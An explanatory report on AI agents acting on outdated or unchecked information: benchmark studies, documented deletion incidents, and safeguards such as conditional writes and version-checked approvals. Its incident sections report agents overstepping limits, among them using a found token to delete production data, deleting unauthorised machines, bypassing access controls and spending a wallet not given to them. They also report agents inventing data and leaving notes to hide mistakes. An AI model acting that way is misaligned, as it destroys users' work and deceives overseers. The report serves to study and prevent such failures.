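Suppose an airline revises its baggage rules once a year and a hotel's availability changes every six hours (both figures are invented). After three days, the chance that the rules have changed is under 1%, while the availability has almost certainly changed. An agent can work out how much time has passed from timestamps, but it has to rely on the model's general knowledge to estimate how often each kind of information changes.

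Models probably have enough of that knowledge, so the more likely problem is that they don't think about time. Cheng and colleagues searched the reasoning of six Qwen3 models that had received timestamps. Between 1% and 3% of the reasoning texts contained a timestamp, and general words such as "time", "date" and "hour" appeared in only 9% to 16%. Turning reasoning on made little or no difference to the scores.

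The models did respond to the length of the conversation, calling tools more often when there were more turns, with or without timestamps. Conversations with more turns often take more time, so the researchers compared conversations with similar delays. The pattern held both for delays of about three minutes and for delays of about three days.

The number of turns since an agent read something is a poor measure of how old that information is. An agent that makes 30 quick tool calls in two minutes has little reason to repeat the first one. If an agent reads a file and then waits overnight for the user to approve its plan, it has good reason to reread the file before continuing, even though only one or two turns have passed.

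### Reminders and training

TicToc tested a system-prompt reminder that the environment might change and that the model should be aware of the time elapsed, but it had little or no effect. The reminder left the model to work out how elapsed time should affect its actions. A longer prompt with example rules for when to call a tool helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but most other models gained little.

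Training worked better. The researchers took five open models with at most 8 billion parameters and used direct preference optimization, a method that presents a model with pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Here one response called the tool and the other answered directly. People had rated each case on a scale S from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (call the tool), and the training demanded a larger gap between the two responses when the ratings were clearer:

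required margin = |S − 1.5|

The margin was thus 1.5 for a unanimous case and 0 for a tie. All five models improved greatly. The researchers trained on 50 scenarios and tested on the other 26, so the models had not just memorized which topics need a fresh look. However, all the scenarios came from the same process, and the timestamps had the same format in training and testing. The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained this way would re-read a file during a long coding task.

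### An appointment that has already passed

The models tested in TicToc date from 2025 or earlier. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on a simpler problem. A user books a medical check-up for May 6, and the agent stores notes about fasting and documents. On June 5 the user returns to the conversation and asks how to plan the evening. The check-up date has passed, though nothing in the conversation shows whether the user went. The agent should give advice for an ordinary evening or ask which event the user has in mind, not tell the user to start fasting.

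The prompt left out the date, but the agent had a clock tool. Four of the five models called it in 105 of 112 cases after the appointment date. Yet they still treated the appointment as upcoming in 42 of the 92 clearly scored responses that followed a clock call.

The researchers could read these four models' reasoning, and found that the models had usually noticed the problem. Across several versions of the test, 346 responses had readable reasoning and a clear score. In 342 of them, the reasoning stated that the date had passed, but in 116 of those 342, the answer still told the user to prepare for the appointment.

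Nearly all of the 116 came from two models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this in 58 of 87 responses and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in 53 of 88. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later version, did it in none of 84. The problem can evidently disappear between versions of a model, although the test doesn't show what changed.

Putting the date in the user's message reduced the number of errors from 71 to 28 in 118 matched cases, and adding a note that the appointment date had passed eliminated them. In TicToc, stating the elapsed time barely helped, possibly because a model told that "thirty days have passed" must still work out what follows from that, while one told that "the appointment date has passed" needs little further inference to decide whether to prepare. A harness can check whether the date in a record has passed, but to judge whether a hotel's availability has changed, it would need some rule about how quickly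 rooms sell.

As a side effect, the models used wording associated with a completed event in 54% of the responses that followed the note. Some of these mentions were hedged, but if a model assumes the user attended, its new belief is also unsupported.

A longer absence didn't make the error less likely. When the test software called the clock for them, the models treated the appointment as upcoming in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and in 30 of 93 after 120 days. Su and colleagues suggest that words such as "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes partly cause the error, because the model reads them as referring to the day of the new question. If so, storing notes with calendar dates would help. All the conversations were invented and in Chinese, and the stored notes included a plan to rest tonight and resume preparing the next day, which made this mistake easy to make.

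### When the correct state is in the prompt

Supplying correct facts through a harness may not solve the problem if a model can state that a date has passed and then ignore it. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested this in *Computation, Not Memory* with a small file system and two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent had to move all unlocked log files to an archive without touching a locked one. Now and then, the agent received a message that a background job had switched a file between locked and unlocked, but the message didn't include the new state. The model could always work this out from the first listing and the later messages.

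The researchers saved 400 prompts for each model at the point where it had to issue a command, then varied the text just before the command. The table shows how many of the attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked file.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| Correct list of every file's location and lock | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% | 4% |

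The models often moved files that the list showed as locked. The list also led them to attempt more actions. Qwen3-8B attempted 101 moves or deletions with the list and 43 without it, so the number of violations didn't fall even though the rate did.

The list replaced the reasoning, and the researchers didn't test the two together, so the result is about models that act without reasoning first, which few agents do in 2026. It does suggest that reasoning helps a model both work out the facts and connect "this file is locked" with "so I must leave it alone".

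Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B made more errors when its old notes stayed in the prompt. In 75 cases, it had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before a new message announced a switch, which locked it. Without reasoning, the model moved the locked file in 31 of these cases with its notes in the prompt, and in 10 with the notes removed. With the notes and fresh reasoning, it still moved the file in 21. All 21 involved files whose locks had switched before, so the model may have mistaken the new announcement for an earlier one. When the researchers numbered the announcements and repeated the test, the errors fell from 26 to 13. A harness could easily number its messages too.

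The researchers also gave models reasoning written for a slightly different history, in which the locked file was unlocked instead. Qwen3-8B then moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, but never did so with its own reasoning. In those cases, it followed the conclusion in the reasoning over the facts in the history. This is a reason to worry about Concord's gap, because repairing a file reading may not help much if an outdated plan comes between the reading and the action.

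### Remembered facts about people

Assistants that keep information about their users face the same problem over longer periods. Suppose a user says in spring that they cycle to work, and mentions in autumn that they broke a leg yesterday. The user hasn't taken back the earlier statement, but an assistant planning next week's commute should no longer suggest the bike.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios of this kind and hid them in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the later remark concerns the same fact, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, as with the broken leg, it concerns a different fact that affects the older one. They asked three questions about each scenario: one directly about whether the old fact still held, one that took it for granted, and one that asked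 for help without mentioning it.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. The next best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 31.3%.

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, related fact |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% |
| Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 71% | 55% |

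The questions in the table are the researchers' examples for the cycling case. Gemini usually identified a fact as out of date when asked, but it mostly accepted questions that assumed the fact was still current.

Some of that compliance is reasonable. A user's latest message is newer evidence than anything in memory, and a person who says they cycle every day may have recovered. Some scenarios are also open to dispute. In one, the user finds a scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the model is expected to infer that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on vacation. The best answer in such cases is often to mention the conflict and ask about it. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at describing a conflict between memories than at asking the question that would settle it.

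Add-on memory systems, which store facts from past conversations and retrieve them when needed, mostly did no better than the plain model. Chao and colleagues examined the strongest of these systems, LightMem. It retrieved the new information for 78% of the questions that took the old fact for granted, but the model still failed 99% of those questions. When new information arrived, LightMem usually found the old entry it conflicted with, but flagged only 3% of these entries as needing an update.

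The researchers' prototype, CUPMem, makes that judgment when new information arrives, marking each related memory as current, outdated or uncertain. It lets the model rely only on the current ones. With the same underlying model, GPT-4o mini, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The improvement was largest on questions that assumed the old fact. On requests that didn't mention it, CUPMem reached only 32% for the same fact and 43% for related ones, well below Gemini without any memory system.

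Using a larger model doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), a follow-up to STALE, reports that the effect of outdated memories changes, and even reverses, with model size.

### Evidence the agent already has

An agent can also overlook an observation that is up to date. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to send new passwords to two employees. After writing to Mike, it tried to open a chat with Mark, but the click failed and the screen still showed Mike's chat. The agent assumed that the click had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. Refreshing old observations would not have helped, because the latest one was correct and only seconds old.

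*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined 100 cases of this kind of error, in which an agent in a simulated household task had ignored new feedback. The researchers asked the model about the relevant fact at each stage. It had no strong belief before acting, was confident of something false just after acting, and changed its belief only slightly after the feedback. Agents may therefore be most likely to ignore feedback right after an action, when they expect a particular result and interpret the next observation accordingly.

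*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) studied failed runs of long tasks. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the agent's mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. The agents acted on that evidence in 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. In one case, an agent whose job was to verify results noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

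The study covered only failures, so it would mostly miss runs in which an agent caught its mistake and recovered, and it can't be used to estimate how often agents overlook evidence in general. Agents responded to the problem in some way in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next step but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

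## Which real accidents came from acting on outdated information?

Only one of the best-documented accidents in which an agent destroyed data came from information that had been true earlier in the task. In February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, unpacked an archive that changed what its next command would delete, and that command deleted the live system behind an online course platform. In the other accidents, the agent either acted on an assumption it had never checked or deleted the wrong thing.

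### A file replaced during a cleanup

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of February 26, he was using Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon's cloud. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. A state file lists the resources Terraform manages. If that file is missing, Terraform plans to create everything from scratch.

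Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he had recently changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one, so Terraform started creating duplicates of resources that already existed. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says there were about a hundred, when he had expected five or six. He stopped the agent and told it to find the duplicates and delete only those.

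Grigorev copied an archive of the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it, so the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the old one. The old file listed the production system his students were using. When the agent had trouble deleting the duplicates one by one, it switched to "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run.

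The command deleted the database, the network and the load balancers. The database held two and a half years of homework and projects, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. Amazon's automatic backups disappeared with it, but the company's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

Until the agent unpacked the archive, "terraform destroy" would have deleted only the duplicates. The mistake was about which state file was now in the folder. The old file still described the production system correctly, which is why Terraform could delete all of it. Listing the state file's contents just before running the command would have shown the production database.

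The agent made this change itself, unlike a colleague's unseen push to a branch, so its context should have included the command that made it. Grigorev's account quotes only a few of the agent's messages, so it's unclear whether the agent overlooked the effect of unpacking the archive or never considered the state file. He documents his own outdated belief more clearly, writing that he still thought they were deleting only the new resources.

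Two of his other beliefs had never been true. He thought the state file was in Amazon's online storage and that the backups would survive the loss of the database. He could have discovered either mistake weeks earlier.

Grigorev blames himself for the loss of the database, because he had rejected the agent's advice to keep the two projects separate and had let it run commands without asking for permission. The headline of Nolan (2026), *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, attributes the loss to the agent.

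### A folder that never existed

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move his coding experiments into a new folder. *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, reports that the command to create the folder failed and the agent misinterpreted the result. The agent then moved the files as if the folder existed. According to the entry's Japanese version, *インシデント 1178*, these moves overwrote all but one of the files. This probably happened because moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file to the folder's name, so each move replaced the file from the previous one.

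The folder had never existed, so this wasn't a stale observation. The agent in MIRAGE-Bench that sent a password to the wrong employee made the same kind of mistake when it assumed its click had worked.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane reports that the agent ran into a problem with a password or key and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume, which held production data.

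When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments used the same volume. Crane's account contains no evidence that the guess had ever been right or that anything the agent had read earlier supported it.

The agent also wrote that it had broken its rules. It had been told not to guess, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. One rule it quoted forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them, but deleting a volume is not a git command, so the agent arguably followed the letter of that rule.

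Crane writes that three months of reservations were gone and that rental companies had no record of customers who were arriving to pick up cars. Railway later recovered the data, which Crane confirmed on April 27 in an update quoted by Tom's Hardware. The two companies disagree about some of the causes. Crane writes that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data and that every token had full access. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that the company also keeps backups offsite and offers narrower tokens, but concedes that its website didn't make clear which token to choose. Neither account involves information that went out of date after it was read.

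### Live databases used as test databases

In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to a personal project's production database and had it repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages such changes. According to Prisma, the classic version of the tool plans a change by replaying all earlier ones in a disposable second database, called a "shadow database". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* reports that the agent gave Prisma the production database's address as that of the shadow database, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

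The agent may have mistaken a live database for a test one. It may instead have known that the address led to production but not that the command, "prisma migrate diff", would empty whatever database it received, since a "diff" normally just compares two things. No account suggests that the address had recently changed.

Two weeks earlier, the engineer Bruno Lemos had asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to generate sample data for local testing. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* reports that the agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup that emptied the users table and any tables that depended on it. In the project's settings, the address labeled as the test database led to the live one.

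That label could have been outdated if the address had once led to a test database. Even then, the agent's reading of the settings would not have been stale by Liu and colleagues' definition, because reopening the file would have returned the same address. The agent needed to check the database itself.

OpenAI traced several other deletions by GPT-5.6 that month to a simpler error. According to the company's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), the model tried to redefine HOME, the variable that holds the path of the user's home folder, to point to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This happened mostly when users had given the agent full access and turned off its protections.

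In some of Anthropic's security tests, Claude mistook real systems for simulated ones. Fortune (2026) reports that the prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but it did because an outside partner had misconfigured the test. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a database belonging to a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude's mistake came from the false information in the prompt and had nothing to do with the date.

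### Permissions that OpenAI's agents never had

A permission can become outdated, much as a reading can. For example, a user might allow an agent to delete a test server, then lend the server to a colleague an hour later. If the agent deletes the server that evening, it has acted on an outdated permission.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which an agent went beyond its permission rather than relying on permission that had expired. A user at OpenAI allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped their running processes and removed working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

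By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had also disclosed 19 incidents on a separate page. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six, which include agents inventing data, writing notes that instructed a later session to hide mistakes, and using a software repository as a message board. None of the six resulted from an outdated reading or permission.

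Two later cases did involve permission. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one agent bypassed the access controls of a government website to download 24 years of hospital data. Another agent found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet in public and spent money from it, though its testers had not given it the wallet. It reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". That is an unchecked guess about the present, like assuming that a branch with "old" in its name is no longer in use. The cases described here are eight of the 19 incidents, so one of the other 11 could still involve outdated information.

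### Which reading was missing

The table covers the seven accidents above in which an agent deleted or overwrote something. The assumptions are inferred from what the agents did, except in the PocketOS case, where the agent stated its assumption afterwards.

| Accident | Apparent assumption | Last true | Reading that would have exposed the error | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Terraform | The command deletes only duplicates | Until the agent unpacked the archive | Contents of the state file | Stale |
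| Gemini CLI | The new folder exists | Never | Listing of the parent folder | Never checked |
| PocketOS | The deletion affects only staging | Never | Which environments use the volume | Never checked |
| Opus 5 and Prisma | The command is safe to run with this address | Never | Tables at the address, and the command's manual | Wrong target |
| Lemos's database | The "test" address leads to a test database | Unknown | Contents of the users table | Wrong target |
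| GPT-5.6 and home folders | The path leads to a temporary folder | Never | The full path, just before deletion | Wrong target |
| GPT-5.6 and virtual machines | Machines 5 to 7 are acceptable substitutes | Never | The user's original message | Wrong target, no permission |

The types overlap. For example, the PocketOS agent also hit the wrong target and ignored an instruction not to guess. "Never checked" fits this accident best because a check would have revealed the wrong target before the deletion. Inspecting each target right before deleting it might have prevented most of these accidents, including the one caused by outdated information. A warning that something had changed since the agent last read it could have helped only in the Terraform accident.

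### Why the cases don't give a rate

Stale information caused one of the seven accidents, or about 14%. Even if these seven were a random sample of all such accidents, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from 0.4% to 58%.

The public cases are also not a random sample. People post the dramatic ones, as they do with chatbots that deny the year, and hardly anyone posts about an agent that overwrote a colleague's paragraph with an older version. Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI's disclosure framework, for example, is voluntary. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by an evaluation group, includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. That split probably depends more on which company publishes such details than on whose agents cause more trouble. Counts by security companies are useful for finding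 cases, but these companies sell protection against the accidents they count.

Calculating an accident rate also requires knowing how many times an accident could have happened. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI knew of "a handful" of deletions and called them extremely rare. A handful could mean one session in a thousand or one in ten million, depending on how often people ran the agent without protections.

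Agents' explanations are weak evidence of what caused an accident, because a model has no separate record of why it chose a command, and the question itself reveals that something went wrong. The forum thread *Another AI fail* quotes Gemini's explanation to Gupta that its commands had sent the files to "an unknown location", and a commenter there objects that this makes no sense. The explanation also conflicts with the incident database's account, in which the files overwrote one another.

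Grigorev's recollections also vary. In his post, the agent announces that it will run "terraform destroy", but in his interview with Rootly, it asks whether it should. The difference matters for deciding whether he approved the command or only failed to stop it.

Reasoning that a model wrote before it acted is better evidence, though Su and colleagues found that models can note an appointment has passed and still tell the user to prepare for it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators get activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. Gupta published what he described as his full session, so outsiders can check at least part of that case.

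An agent's log may not be enough to show that it acted on a stale observation. In the booking website example, the agent's transcript would show that it listed the branch correctly and then deleted it, and only the server's log would show the colleague's push in between. If nobody compares the two, the accident looks like a careless deletion, so public reports probably undercount accidents caused by outdated information.

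OpenAI's system card describes a test of a similar problem, which plants a user's changes in the agent's workspace and scores whether the agent can finish its task without overwriting them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on preserving the changes, and the same on preserving them while also completing the task. OpenAI had previously relied on extra instructions to be careful, but trained GPT-5.6 to preserve users' changes without those instructions. The test makes conflicts deliberately difficult, so its scores don't show how often agents overwrite people's work in ordinary use.

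## How should an agent re-check before an action that is hard to undo?

Before an action that is hard or impossible to undo, an agent should read the relevant state again, even if its last reading is only seconds old. The state can still change between the re-check and the action, so the agent should also make the action conditional on the state it has just read, if the receiving system supports this. An extra reading is often not worthwhile before a small edit that is easy to reverse.

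### When a re-check pays

A re-check is worth making if the loss it prevents, on average, is larger than its cost:

chance of a change since the last reading × loss if the agent acts on the old state > cost of the re-check

If changes come at random and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one change in a given time is 1 − e^(−rate × time), as in the earlier example of baggage rules and hotel rooms.

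Suppose people change the booking website's old branch an average of 0.02 times an hour, or once every 50 hours, and the agent last read it 30 minutes ago. The chance that it has changed since then is 1 − e^(−0.02 × 0.5), or about 1%. Suppose also that reading the branch again takes 0.1 minute.

Suppose a re-check takes 0.1 minute and skipping it has a 1% chance of leading to a mistake. If a wrong deletion would destroy 10,000 minutes of work (about a month for one person), skipping the re-check loses 100 minutes on average, a thousand times as long as the re-check takes. If the action is an edit that would take 5 minutes to fix, skipping the re-check loses 0.05 minute on average. That is half the time the re-check takes, so the agent should go ahead without it.

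With these numbers, a re-check is worthwhile whenever the possible loss is more than ten minutes. Whether to re-check also depends on the age of the reading. It is worthwhile before the deletion once the reading is about two seconds old, and before the edit once the reading is about an hour old.

An agent rarely knows how often the system changes, but it hardly needs to know before a serious action. If its reading is 30 minutes old, re-checking before the deletion is worthwhile unless people change the branch less than once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. The edit is harder to decide, because re-checking is worthwhile only if the file changes more than about once a day. The project's history can show whether it does. If the log shows no change for 60 days, the rate is probably below three changes in 60 days, the usual 95% limit for an event that hasn't happened yet, and the agent can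 skip the re-check before the edit. It should still re-check before the deletion, because doing so would be worthwhile even at a hundredth of that rate.

The formula makes several assumptions that often fail. It assumes that changes happen at a steady rate, but teams don't work that way. If all the changes fall within a 40-hour working week, the same average means 0.084 changes an hour during working hours, and the chance that something has changed since a reading taken 30 minutes ago rises from 1% to 4%. The formula also assumes that every change makes the action wrong. If only one change in ten does, the agent should use a tenth of the rate. Finally, the formula assumes that the re-check finds every change, which it won't if it reads a cached copy instead of the original.

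Finally, it assumes that the agent has already read the state once, correctly. In most of the accidents in the previous section, the agent had never read it. The risk in those cases depends on the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, which is usually far above 1%, rather than on the chance that the state has changed.

An agent can also reduce the loss from a mistake. If it renames the old branch now and leaves the deletion for next month, a mistake can be fixed in a few minutes without losing a month of work.

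### The gap between checking and acting

The check-to-use gap is the time between reading a state and acting on it. If the state changes during this gap, the agent can make what security engineers call a TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use") error. If the agent reads the branch again three seconds before deleting it, the chance of a change in that time is about 1 in 60,000, and the average loss falls from 100 minutes to 10 seconds.

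An agent can't easily make the gap between observation and action much shorter than a few seconds, because the model has to process what it observes before it can act. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average gap of 6.51 seconds on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and gaps of 4 to 15 seconds on Android phones.

Random changes seldom fall in the short gap between a check and the write that follows it, but an attacker can time a change to land there. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested both situations on a PostgreSQL database, using 16 operations such as restarting a job or granting a role. In one experiment, a second program made its change between the check and the write, and 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. In another, up to 16 programs made changes at random times. At most 0.2% of writes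 were unsafe with a separate check, while the share without a check reached 66% in one of the busiest settings.

A re-check protects well against changes that happen by chance between the check and the action, but barely at all against someone who can time a change to fall in that gap. It may also fail when two agents follow the same schedule, because their actions can collide repeatedly.

To close the gap between the check and the action, the system that holds the state must compare versions and make the change in a single step that nothing can interrupt, called a conditional write. When the agent reads the state, the system also returns a marker for that version, such as a number. The agent's harness sends the marker back with the change, and the system makes the change only if the marker matches the current version. Otherwise, it rejects the change.

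### Edits to files

Ordinary file systems have no such marker, so coding tools build a substitute. *Fix stale edits*, a change by Feldman, added one to the code editor Zed in late 2025. Whenever the built-in agent reads a file, Zed records when the file was last modified. If that modification time has changed when the agent tries to edit the file, even to an earlier time, Zed rejects the edit and tells the agent to read the file again. After a successful edit, Zed records the new time so that the agent's own changes don't block its next edit. Zed also rejects the edit if the user has unsaved changes in the file, and tells the agent to stop and ask the user to save them.

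This protection can fail in two ways. Zed has nothing to compare if the agent never read the file. Zed also makes the comparison before the model generates the text of the edit, so the file could change unnoticed in the next few seconds.

Claude Code has made its comparison later in the process. According to finisky's *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, an outside account from April 2026, the tool checked the file before asking the user for permission and again after approval, immediately before writing. The later check matters because a user can leave a permission request open for minutes. If only the modification time had changed, which can happen when a backup or antivirus program touches a file, the tool compared the contents and allowed the edit if they were identical. Another program could still write to the file between the last comparison and the edit, but that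 gap is far shorter than the seconds a model needs.

According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code versions before 2.1.208 refused any edit to a file that had changed since the agent read it. Since that version, the edit can go ahead if the exact text the agent wants to replace still appears unambiguously in the file and the tool can read the file without asking permission. The edit result then includes a notice to the model that the file contains other changes.

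The new rule allows an edit even if other parts of the file have changed, but those changes sometimes matter. Suppose an agent adds the sentence "orders under 100 pay for shipping" to a shop's help page, and someone has just lowered the threshold to 50 in another paragraph. The text the agent replaces is still there, so the edit succeeds and the page contradicts itself. Since version 2.1.228, newer Claude models can also overwrite an existing file they have never read in the session, under similar conditions. An agent with a shell can also change a file through a command that makes no comparison.

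### A branch deletion, from fetch to refusal

Git normally rejects a push that would drop commits from a branch on the server. This rule wouldn't have saved the colleague's fix in the booking website example, because Git accepts deletions unless the server's settings forbid them, according to the manual for its push command. The agent can add its own condition with the option `--force-with-lease`.

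- At 10:02 the agent fetches the branch "old-checkout". It ends at commit 4f1c9a2, and all its commits are also in the main line of work. The agent notes the commit's identifier.
- At 10:25 the colleague pushes her fix. The branch on the server now ends at 9b7e310.
- At 10:45 the agent runs `git push --force-with-lease=old-checkout:4f1c9a2 origin :old-checkout`. The colon before the last name means "delete", and the option makes the deletion depend on the branch still ending at 4f1c9a2.
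- Git finds 9b7e310, rejects the push and leaves the branch in place. As Costa (2016), in *git push force with lease*, explains, the error message contains the words "stale info" and is a prompt to fetch again.
- The agent fetches the branch, finds a commit that is not in the main line, and asks the team before going any further.

The option also works without a commit identifier, but much less safely. Git then compares the server's branch with its local record of that branch, which every fetch updates. Suppose the agent's code editor fetches in the background at 10:30. The local record moves to 9b7e310, which the model has never seen. At 10:45 the record and the server match, so Git deletes the branch along with the fix. Git's manual warns that a background fetch "trivially" defeats this form of the option. It recommends naming the expected commit or, when overwriting a branch, adding `--force-if-includes`,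 which makes Git check that the local work has incorporated the fetched commits.

### Web services, databases and Terraform

Web services can use HTTP, the protocol for requesting web pages, to reject a change if the record has been modified since the client read it. The server sends a version tag, called an ETag, with a page or record, and the client returns the tag in a header named If-Match when it replaces or deletes that record. If the tag no longer matches, the server responds with error 412 and changes nothing. Fielding, an editor of the HTTP standard, says the purpose is to prevent the "lost update" problem, in which one client accidentally overwrites another's change. An agent has to send the actual tag because, as http.dev's *If-Match* explains, an asterisk in its place only requires that the record exists.

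In a database, the marker is usually a column with a number that goes up with every change. An agent that read version 17 of a record can send this command:

`UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true, version = 18 WHERE id = 5 AND version = 17`

If another program has changed the record, its version is no longer 17, so no row matches the command and the database changes nothing. The harness has to treat "0 rows changed" as a failed update and report the failure to the model, because otherwise the model may assume the update succeeded.

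Terraform, the program in Grigorev's accident, can save a plan of its changes and carry it out later. According to an explanation in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, started by kansberry, a saved plan contains the serial number and "lineage" of Terraform's record of its resources. The serial number increases with each new version of the record, while the lineage is an identifier that stays the same for the whole series of versions. Terraform applies the plan only if both match those of the latest record.

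This check would probably have stopped Grigorev's deletion if the agent had saved a plan for it before unpacking the archive, because the two state files came from separate series. But "terraform destroy" without a saved plan makes a new plan from whatever state file it finds. The check also uses only Terraform's own record, so it can miss a change that somebody made by hand in the cloud provider's control panel.

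### Which changes should stop a write

A version number goes up even when a change is harmless. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent wants to promote a data snapshot to official use. Before the agent acts, the snapshot's version rises from 17 to 18, either because an auditor added a note or because the snapshot failed validation. Only the failure should stop the promotion, but a version check blocks it in both cases. The agent can instead make the write conditional on the actual requirements, such as "validation has passed and nobody has promoted this snapshot yet".

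The researchers compared the methods in scripted trials, in which the other program always made its change inside the gap.

| Check | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Trials completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Version number in the write | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Requirements in the write | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

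Zheng and colleagues chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, so the percentages wouldn't carry over to a real system. The two zeros in the last row also depend on the list of requirements being complete. When the researchers added five dangers that weren't on the list, such as a second snapshot that somebody had promoted in the meantime, checking the list missed all five. Checking the version number caught three but missed the two in which the change was in another table, for instance when a new job had started to use a file that the agent was about to delete.

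Adding the condition "and nothing refers to this file" to the deletion worked if the new reference was already in the database, but failed in all 100 trials in which the other program was still adding it. The deletion became safe once both programs had to lock the file's record before doing anything else.

*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses a factory line to illustrate another weakness of listing requirements. If someone pauses and restarts the line between the agent's reading and its action, the requirement "the line is running" holds both times. A version number would reveal the interruption, which matters if the safety rules require the line to have run throughout. For an agent about to delete something, a version number is a sensible default, since after a needless refusal the agent only has to read again. Requirements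 are better for records that change constantly, where a version check would block nearly every action.

The harness, rather than the model, should also supply the marker. In the same study, when models had to copy the version number into their requests, 4.9% of the decisions led to unsafe writes. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 44% of its requests. If it wrote 18 after reading 17, and a harmful change then raised the version to 18, the check passed. When the harness supplied the number from its own record, there were no unsafe writes.

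A harness could also get this wrong by relying on Git's local record. That record holds the newest version any program has fetched, including in the background, which may not be the version the model based its decision on. The harness needs to store the version it showed the model.

### Approvals given for an earlier state

Many companies require a person to approve an agent's riskier actions, and waiting for an answer makes the check-to-use gap much longer. If the state changes an average of 0.02 times an hour, an approval that arrives eight hours after the agent's reading has a 15% chance of applying to a state that no longer exists. The approval remains in place even if the state has changed, so a system that checks only whether the action was approved will allow it.

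*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) demonstrates this with live models. One session read a protected file and asked for permission to change it. While the request was waiting, a second session got approval to change the file and wrote a newer version. The system then released the first session's approved write. It checked who was asking, the file's path, the type of operation and the current permissions, but not which version of the file the approval was for, so the write replaced the newer version. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often the failure happens.

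An approval should name the exact action, its target and the version of the target that the person saw, and the write should go through only if the target is still at that version. Terraform's saved plans come close to this. HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, describes runs that wait between planning and applying until an authorized person approves the specific plan, which goes stale if Terraform's record of the system changes. If the target has changed since the approval, showing the person only what changed takes less of their time than a whole new review.

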